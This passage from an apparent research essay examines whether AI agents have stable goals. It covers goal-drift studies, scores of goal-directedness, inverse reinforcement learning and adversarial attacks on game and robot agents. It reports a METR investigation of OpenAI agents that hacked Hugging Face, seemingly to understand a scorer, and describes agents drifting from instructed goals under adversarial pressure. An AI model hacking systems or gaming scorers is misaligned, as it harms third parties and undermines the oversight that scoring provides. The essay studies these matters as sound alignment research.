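Other researchers have looked for evidence of goals in what agents do, instead of inferring from their errors that they have none. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities towards a given goal. This definition addresses the main weakness of the argument from collapse, which treats a lack of skill as a lack of goals. Suppose a model measures lengths accurately when that is its only task, but guesses them carelessly when building a tower. The guesses count against its goal-directedness because it was able to measure accurately. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

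An agent can also gradually drift from a goal it started out pursuing. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and measured how far the agents departed from it when their surroundings offered competing goals, or after they had pursued another goal as a means to an end. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over long periods and when they were under adversarial pressure. Agents of different capability differed greatly in how well they kept to the goal.

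The researchers found evidence that one cause is pattern-matching, which agents become more prone to as the record of a run grows longer. An agent that has bought the same kind of asset fifty times might buy it again because the text so far is full of such purchases, even though its instructions now call for something else. This resembles the habitual runner, except that the agent picks up the habit from its own recent actions instead of from training. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the same code, argues that pressure from the context can undermine agents' goals.

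Drift is evidence that an agent lacks a stable goal in the strict sense, but it doesn't fit the hot mess hypothesis well either. An agent can only drift from a goal it was following, and an agent that moves steadily towards a competing goal is making a consistent error rather than scattered ones.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) more closely tests what agents respond to, by first measuring an agent's capabilities and then changing its environment in controlled ways. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks in which it had to achieve one thing to achieve another. But irrelevant features that resembled goals could influence it. These results are roughly comparable to the Sokoban agent's handling of new walls and the maze agent's attraction to an empty corner. The study also used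 probes trained on the agent's activations to test for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned. This method could eventually show whether an agent still represents its goal when its behaviour departs from that goal.

Evidence of sustained effort also comes from outside the laboratory. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a July incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Their report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how a scorer worked. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* also reports this conclusion.

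"Scattered error" poorly describes agents that work together for days towards one end. But the finding does not show that they had a stable goal. Understanding a scorer is more likely to be a means than an end. An agent might want to understand it to score well, to complete the task as it interpreted its instructions, or to satisfy some narrower tendency that training had strengthened. A single incident is also weak evidence of how often agents behave like this, since investigators studied it because of its consequences.

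Hägele and colleagues' framework allows for such behaviour. They divide bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what the developers intended. They did not think their tasks had badly specified objectives. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect more capable models to make mostly consistent errors, because these models learn the faulty objective well. Their results therefore concern goals that nobody trained for, and do not suggest that agents will pursue a badly chosen reward incoherently.

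### Goals from the prompt

The game agents received no instructions, so if the maze agent steers towards cheese, the cause must lie in its network. A language-model agent usually gets its goal from a prompt at the start of a run, and the goal stays in the text it processes at every step. The prompt can keep its behaviour coherent, just as a list lets a shopper buy the right things without remembering them. Without the prompt, the agent may stop pursuing the goal.

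An agent can follow an instruction only if something in its network makes it act on the prompt, and a general disposition to do what the prompt asks might count as a latent goal. That goal differs from the one in the prompt. An agent that repairs a program today and deletes it tomorrow, each time on request, may follow instructions consistently without having any lasting goal for programs. Studies of drift mostly measure how strongly an instruction influences an agent, and that influence can weaken without changing any goal its network learned.

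Human text is another source of apparent aims, because a model trained to continue it can write as a single-minded schemer or as someone who can't decide. Hägele and colleagues show Sonnet 4 switching between two answers in almost every attempt at a question about disconnection, an example they chose for its unusually high variance. The model might have no preference, or it might be imitating two kinds of character from human writing, each with a settled view. We wouldn't need the second explanation for a robot that sometimes falls to the left and sometimes to the right.

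Researchers could still adapt the method from the game experiments. Just as they moved the coin in CoinRun, they could change or remove a language-model agent's stated goal while keeping its task and training the same. If the agent then pursued whatever the new prompt named, its goal would have come from the prompt. If it kept working skilfully towards the same outcome despite instructions to pursue a different one, that would be better evidence of a latent goal than consistent answers to exam questions.

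## How to tell a goal from arbitrary extrapolation

An adversarial policy comes from a long search for ways to make the victim fail. It shows the worst behaviour the search found, which may be very different from what the victim does in a typical unfamiliar situation. Almost any agent of limited skill will have such a weakness somewhere. Even people who badly want to win at chess fall into traps they have never seen before.

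### How much an exploit should change one's mind

Suppose an attacker tries n situations, chosen independently, and the victim fails badly in a fraction q of all situations. The chance that the attacker finds at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose an agent with a stable goal fails in one situation in ten million, and an agent with only habits fails in one in 100,000. An attacker that tries 20 million random situations will find a failure in the first agent with probability 0.86, and in the second almost certainly. The second agent fails a hundred times as often, but the attacker is only 1.16 times as likely to succeed against it. Real attackers learn from earlier attempts, which should bring both probabilities even closer to 1.

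Bayes' rule converts this ratio into a change of opinion:

odds of habits after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | habits) / P(evidence | goal)

If someone starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely, learning that an exploit exists should raise their probability for the habits explanation from 50% to about 54%.

How an agent fails can be better evidence than the fact that it fails. Suppose researchers remove whatever confused the agent, put its target in a new place that it can observe, and watch where it goes. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that an agent with a goal heads for the new place with probability 0.6, since it may lack the skill to get there, and an agent with only habits does so with probability 0.1. If the agent heads for the new place, the odds that it has a goal rise sixfold, which raises the probability from 46% to about 84%. If it doesn't,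 the probability of habits rises from 54% to 72%. The exact figures matter less than the reason the test is informative. It separates the two explanations because we expect different behaviour under each once the target moves, whereas we expect an exploit under both.

The amount of search needed to find an exploit is somewhat more informative than the exploit's existence. In the example, the attacker would need about ten million attempts on average to find a failure in the first agent and 100,000 in the second. But the amount of search depends on how rare the agent's failures are, and poor perception or skill can make failures common. The early-passing attack on KataGo took far less computing than the ring attack, but that is no reason to think KataGo has less of a goal when it passes than when it neglects a ring.

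### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Even knowing an agent's entire policy would not reveal its goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. It may also include rewards that are the same in the observed situations but differ elsewhere, such as a reward for crossing the line and a reward for moving forwards.

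If the agent really is optimal, watching it in enough different environments can separate such rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this remedy fails when the agent may make mistakes. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the agent's biases, false beliefs and limits of foresight. An observer sees only the agent's policy, π. For any reward function, some planner produces π, because one can choose a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

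Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme accounts that fit any policy. In the first, the robot runner that falls in front of a sprawling blocker wants nothing, and its planner would produce the same movements for any reward. In the second, the runner wants to make exactly the movements it makes, including the fall, and carries them out perfectly. In the third, it wants to avoid exactly those movements and always chooses the worst action by its own standard.

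Preferring simple explanations does not rule out these absurd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any account of the runner must contain enough information to generate its policy, and each absurd account adds only a short instruction. A sensible account must also specify which of the runner's movements are mistakes, so it will probably be longer. Every sensible account also has an opposite of nearly the same length, in which the reward is reversed and the planner minimizes it instead of maximizing it.

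This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and in some contrived languages the sensible account would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann were also writing about how a machine could infer human preferences, and they conclude that it would need assumptions about people's rewards or reasoning that it could not get from observation alone.

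The same problem arises when someone defends a collapsing agent by saying that it has a goal but a false belief. If the runner falls to the right, the defender can say that it expected a lunge from the left. If it stands still, the defender can say that it thought the race was over. A defender who may choose a new belief for every movement can reconcile any collapse with any goal. People who explain the collapse by habits can do the same by positing a new habit each time.

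The explanation is useful only if it limits which beliefs it can use. The belief should be one we would expect from the agent's training, it should persist as long as the agent's information stays the same, and it should show in something other than the mistake it is meant to explain. KataGo's misjudgement of rings meets these conditions fairly well. Rings are rare in self-play, the mistake recurs in many games, and it appears in KataGo's value estimates as well as its moves. Nobody has identified a belief of the robot runner that meets these conditions.

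Knowing how an agent works internally also helps, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about observers who see only behaviour. David Wu wrote the code for KataGo's search, so anyone can read how it turns estimates into moves. Saying that KataGo has the goal of losing, and a search that picks the moves least likely to achieve it, would only be an awkward way to describe the same program.

### Goals as a gain in prediction

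Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It is justified to the extent that it predicts well. An alternative, which he calls the physical stance, is to predict behaviour from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics explains its motion better. A thermostat can be described as a device that switches on the heating below a certain temperature or as an agent that wants to keep the room near that temperature, and the two descriptions are about equally short. For the third example, a game-playing computer, the paper uses the policy network of AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, without search.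 A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal. By this standard KataGo's network could count as an agent even without search, although the same description would poorly predict its play around rings.

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device if the best description of it is a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the best description is a goal that it pursues. Starting from even odds,

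P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over a range of possible agents, and M_d is their probability averaged over a range of possible devices. The agents in the simplest version take one of the best actions for their goal with probability 1 − ε, and some other action with probability ε. In the general version an agent may be uncertain about its environment, but it has to start with a definite set of beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule as it observes more. It cannot acquire a convenient false belief at the moment of its mistake.

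The method also allows an agent to change its goal, but the model assigns a probability of only 1/(t + 1) to a change at step t. An account with one change of goal may still predict the behaviour well, but an account with a new goal at every step will give the behaviour a very low probability. This usefully constrains explanations based on context-dependent motives, which could otherwise fit any behaviour.

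Langosco and colleagues used the formula to check their definition of goal misgeneralization in a small grid, where every accessible square could be a goal. They generated paths of several kinds. In one, the goal had moved but the policy went to its old position. This path was far more probable under the agent models, and the formula gave a probability above 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. In another, the start had moved and the policy got stuck. The negative logarithm of the path's probability was 72 under the agent models and 69 under the device models, so

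P(agent | behaviour) = 1 / (1 + e^(72 − 69)) ≈ 0.05

The paper gives 0.067, presumably because it worked from unrounded figures.

The formula classified these paths as intended, but they were simple cases made to test it. An agent with a goal would also get stuck if it misread its surroundings from the new starting point, and the formula would probably classify it as a device unless the agent models included that misreading. A low probability that the system is an agent after a collapse therefore shows only that the agent models considered predict its behavior badly. The system could still be an agent with a false belief that those models left out. Langosco and colleagues add that useful ranges of goals are hard to define, that the calculation soon becomes impractical in complex environments, and that situations with several agents don't fit the framework naturally.

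### A score for a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a probability. They first choose a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of success that an agent could have at U, they construct the policy that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as possible. They then find which of these policies best predicts the actual agent, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing. For a single decision among k actions, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is

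MEG(π) = max over β of E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k)]

where the average E is over what the agent π actually does and

π_β(a | s) = exp(β · E[U | a, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | a′, s])

with the sum taken over all available actions a′. When β is 0 the modelled policy is random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best-fitting policy also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, so

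MEG = 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because avoidance that consistent is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the second mouse a negative score.

The mouse example also shows how an attack affects the score. Suppose the mouse always finds the cheese in ordinary trials, but an adversary has discovered a wall pattern that always sends it the wrong way. The mouse's network stays the same throughout, but its score changes with the share of trials that include the pattern. With no attacks, it scores 0.69. If a tenth of the trials include the pattern, it scores about 0.37, and if half do, it scores 0. If all of them do, the score returns to 0.69, but now for avoiding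 the cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a utility function predicts behaviour in the situations the agent happens to meet, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. They suggest that a true goal might keep predicting behaviour when researchers intervene, while a spurious one would predict it only in familiar conditions, but they leave this to future work.

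Their experiments also show why success at an easy task is poor evidence of a goal. An agent in a windy grid had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to a region extending up to four squares along two edges, the best policy's goal-directedness score fell, because more policies would have done well by accident. The runner's task has the same drawback, since its finish line is wide and straight ahead.

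The paper proves that if an agent's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, its score for that step will be at least as high as its score for the outcome. A high score for collecting keys therefore cannot show whether the agent's goal is to collect keys or to open chests with them. To find out, researchers would have to make keys useless, as Langosco and colleagues did with half the keys in their experiment.

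The score depends heavily on which outcomes researchers choose to measure. An agent whose choices are never random gets the maximum score for producing its own actions, so a language model's score for producing its own text would be uninformative. If an agent pursues something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence for a goal, and warn that a low score does not mean there is no goal.

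*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that their definition has conceptual and technical problems, that searching for goals inside a network also has problems, and that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. Orseau and colleagues had already accepted that whether something counts as an agent depends on the observer's prior knowledge. But researchers can test explanations of a collapse without an objective measure of goals. They need two explanations that lead to different predictions, and they need to agree in advance which result would favour which explanation.

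### Regular behaviour without an aim

The suspicion that agents extrapolate arbitrarily suggests that they behave chaotically off-distribution. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something more orderly. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on less familiar inputs, such as blurred photographs, or sketches of objects that the networks had seen only in photographs. The less familiar the inputs, the closer the predictions generally came to one constant answer,

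f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

where y₁ to y_N are the correct answers in the training data and L is the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. This is the best answer the network could give without looking at the input. For a network that classifies images, it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

Kang and colleagues attribute this to weaker activations in the network's later layers. Unfamiliar inputs are a poorer match for the patterns those layers respond to, so they activate them less. The output then depends mostly on constants that the network adds regardless of the input, and in trained networks these constants produced an output close to f*. The effect appeared with three kinds of loss and in both convolutional networks and transformers, but not for every kind of unfamiliar input.

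In one experiment the default answer looked like caution. A network could name the class of an image, for a reward of 1 if it was right and −4 if it was wrong, or abstain and receive 0. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns on average

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

so abstaining is the best choice for a network that cannot see the image. Kang and colleagues trained some networks to predict these rewards and had them choose the option with the highest prediction. As the images became noisier, these networks abstained more often. Other networks, trained only to name the class, almost never abstained. An observer might say that the first kind had a goal of avoiding risk. Yet neither kind had trained on the noisy images, and the difference came from the default answer that each form of training left behind.

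Consistent behaviour in unfamiliar situations is therefore not enough to show that an agent has a goal. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that couldn't see the training levels would do best to go right most of the time. A drift towards this default might help explain why agents still go right when the coin has moved. This is only a conjecture, because Kang and colleagues did not study agents that act over many steps. It also can't be the whole explanation, since an agent that always took the same action would not dodge enemies.

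The exceptions are more relevant to attacks. When Kang and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits with a standard adversarial method, the network's predictions moved away from the default, and its activations became stronger than for ordinary digits. They suggest that the attack shapes its inputs to match the network's weights. This could be why unfamiliar and adversarial opponents affected the robot runner so differently. KataGo's estimates around rings don't look like a drift to a default either. One player wins each game of self-play, so the best estimate without seeing the board would be about 50%, but KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 99%.

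In another exception, a network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages as researchers added speckled noise. The researchers think it may have learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. This error is much like a false belief, but the network only estimates ages and doesn't act towards any goal. To show that a victim has a goal and a mistaken belief, we therefore need evidence both that it misjudged its situation and that, if it had judged correctly, it would have acted differently in a way that served the goal.

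### What robustness would show

If collapse is weak evidence against a goal, one might hope that resistance to collapse would be strong evidence for one. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result about what such resistance requires. They measure an agent's regret,

δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy]

after various changes to its environment. Each change fixes or shifts one or more variables, or does so with some probability. Under certain assumptions, they prove that an agent with low regret after all such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment, meaning a model of which variables affect which others and how strongly. For small δ the model's error grows in proportion to δ, and for an optimal agent the model is exact.

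The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's choices. In a simplified example, option B beats option A by an unknown amount x under normal conditions, but A beats B by 1 when someone fixes a certain variable. If the variable is fixed with probability p, the best choice changes from B to A when p = (1 − p)x. So if an optimal agent switches at p = 0.2, x must be 0.25. An observer can recover the whole model by finding where the agent switches under many different changes. Richens and Everitt compare such an agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a new treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

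The theorem cannot establish that an agent has a goal, because it assumes the utility function is known. It also uses "learned" to mean only that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's policy, whatever is inside the agent. A vast table listing the best choice after every possible change would qualify. Similarly, a person could follow a table of perfect replies for noughts and crosses, and so never be exploited, without knowing that the game has a winner.

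The theorem implies that an agent without an accurate causal model cannot be robust to all such changes, but it doesn't show that an agent that fails after them has no causal model. Even an agent with an accurate model may fail because it has too little time to work out what follows from it, much as the Sokoban agent failed some levels that it could solve after a pause. The theorem gives even less support to the conclusion that a fragile agent has no goal. An agent that always maximized the same utility using a partly wrong model would do well in some conditions and badly in others, as the victims do. But habits formed in the same conditions could have the same effect.

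The proof also covers only tasks in which the agent's choice does not affect the part of the environment that determines its payoff, such as classifying an image. Runners and Go players change their surroundings with every move, so the proof does not strictly apply to them. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, going by its title, does so.

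### Testing the two runners

The imagined planner and habitual runner fell in the same way, so a record of the fall can't tell them apart. The first step is to correct or remove the information that caused the fall. Masking the whole opponent, as in the robot experiments, keeps both runners upright. Masking one joint at a time would be more precise. If the planner fell because it mistook the blocker's outstretched leg for a lunge, correcting the readings for that leg should be enough to keep it upright. The habitual runner might recover too, but researchers would then know what triggered the fall and could design better tests around it.

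Extra computation helps only an agent that can use it. The planner could look further ahead and discover that leaning away from the supposed lunge ends in a fall, but the habitual runner has nothing more to compute. Extra computation fixed KataGo's errors in many ring positions and the Sokoban agent's errors in most of its trap levels. If it doesn't help, that is only weak evidence that the agent isn't planning, because a planner that starts from a wrong estimate of the blocker's position may just plan more carefully for a situation that doesn't exist.

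Blocking the usual route, as in the detour suggested for CoinRun, gives better evidence of what the agent is trying to reach than an open track does, because few policies would get through a gap at one side of a barrier by accident. Moving the finish line would be better still, but it wouldn't affect the existing robot runner, whose inputs do not include the line. Researchers would have to train a new runner that observes the line at different distances ahead, then test it with the line behind it. They should not put the line behind it during training, because it might then learn to turn round as one more habit.

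Comparing runners trained from different random seeds would test whether the fall is an accident of one training run. The ring weakness in Go programs is not. Neither result would show whether the runners have a goal, since a blind spot could recur across seeds in runners that plan and in runners that act from habit. The default answers that Kang and colleagues found also recurred across training runs, though they served no aim.

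Predicting new failures in advance is the best protection against inventing beliefs to fit each fall. Suppose the planner's defenders claim that it mistakes a certain posture for a lunge from the left, and commit themselves to predicting which way it will fall in ten new postures, some of them mirror images. They give each prediction a probability of 0.8. A rival who would accept any belief afterwards can't favour either direction beforehand and has to give each a probability of 0.5. If the defenders are right eight times, the evidence favours them by

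(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.9

to 1. These numbers are invented as well. Such a result would support the claim about perception, and the same method could then test claims about where the runner is heading. Someone who explains the fall by habits should make predictions too, and might do just as well.

Finally, researchers could look for activations that represent the finish line and edit them, as others did with the maze and Sokoban agents' targets. Reading them during an attack would be most informative. If the activations still encoded the line's position as the runner fell, and correcting only the runner's estimate of the blocker made it run toward the line again, this would be direct evidence that the runner has a goal but a false belief about the blocker. If researchers found no such activations, the runner might still have a goal, represented in a way they had not looked for.

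In the table, "none" marks a test missing from the main studies of that agent, though someone else may have run it.

| Test | Robots | KataGo | CoinRun agents | Maze agent | Sokoban agent | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore or remove information | Masked runner recovers | Breaking the ring with one stone changes the estimate | None | None | None | None |
| Add search or time | Does not apply | Often finds the winning move | Does not apply | Does not apply | Solves most trap levels | Errors slightly less scattered in most models |
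| Move the target or block the usual route | None | Wins if barred from passing early | Ignore the coin and run through the end wall; no detour tested | Reaches the cheese at most forks | Plans around new walls | Drift towards competing goals |
| Compare separately trained agents | Attacks succeed unevenly on three wrestlers | Other programs share the ring weakness | Ignore the coin across ten seeds | One influence varies across 13 networks | Similar weights in four other networks | Trends differ between families |
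| Predict new cases in advance | Ants resisted better, as expected, but have steadier bodies | Transformer lost to rings, against Wu's hypothesis | None | Effects of swapped activations only partly as expected | Failed all the levels built to trap it | None |
| Edit an internal target | None | None | None | One changed number often redirects it | Edited plans usually redirect it | None |

The last row is empty for both the robots and KataGo, the agents that trained adversaries defeated. Combining an attack with such edits may be easiest with the Sokoban agent, because researchers can already read its plans and know one kind of level that it fails to solve.
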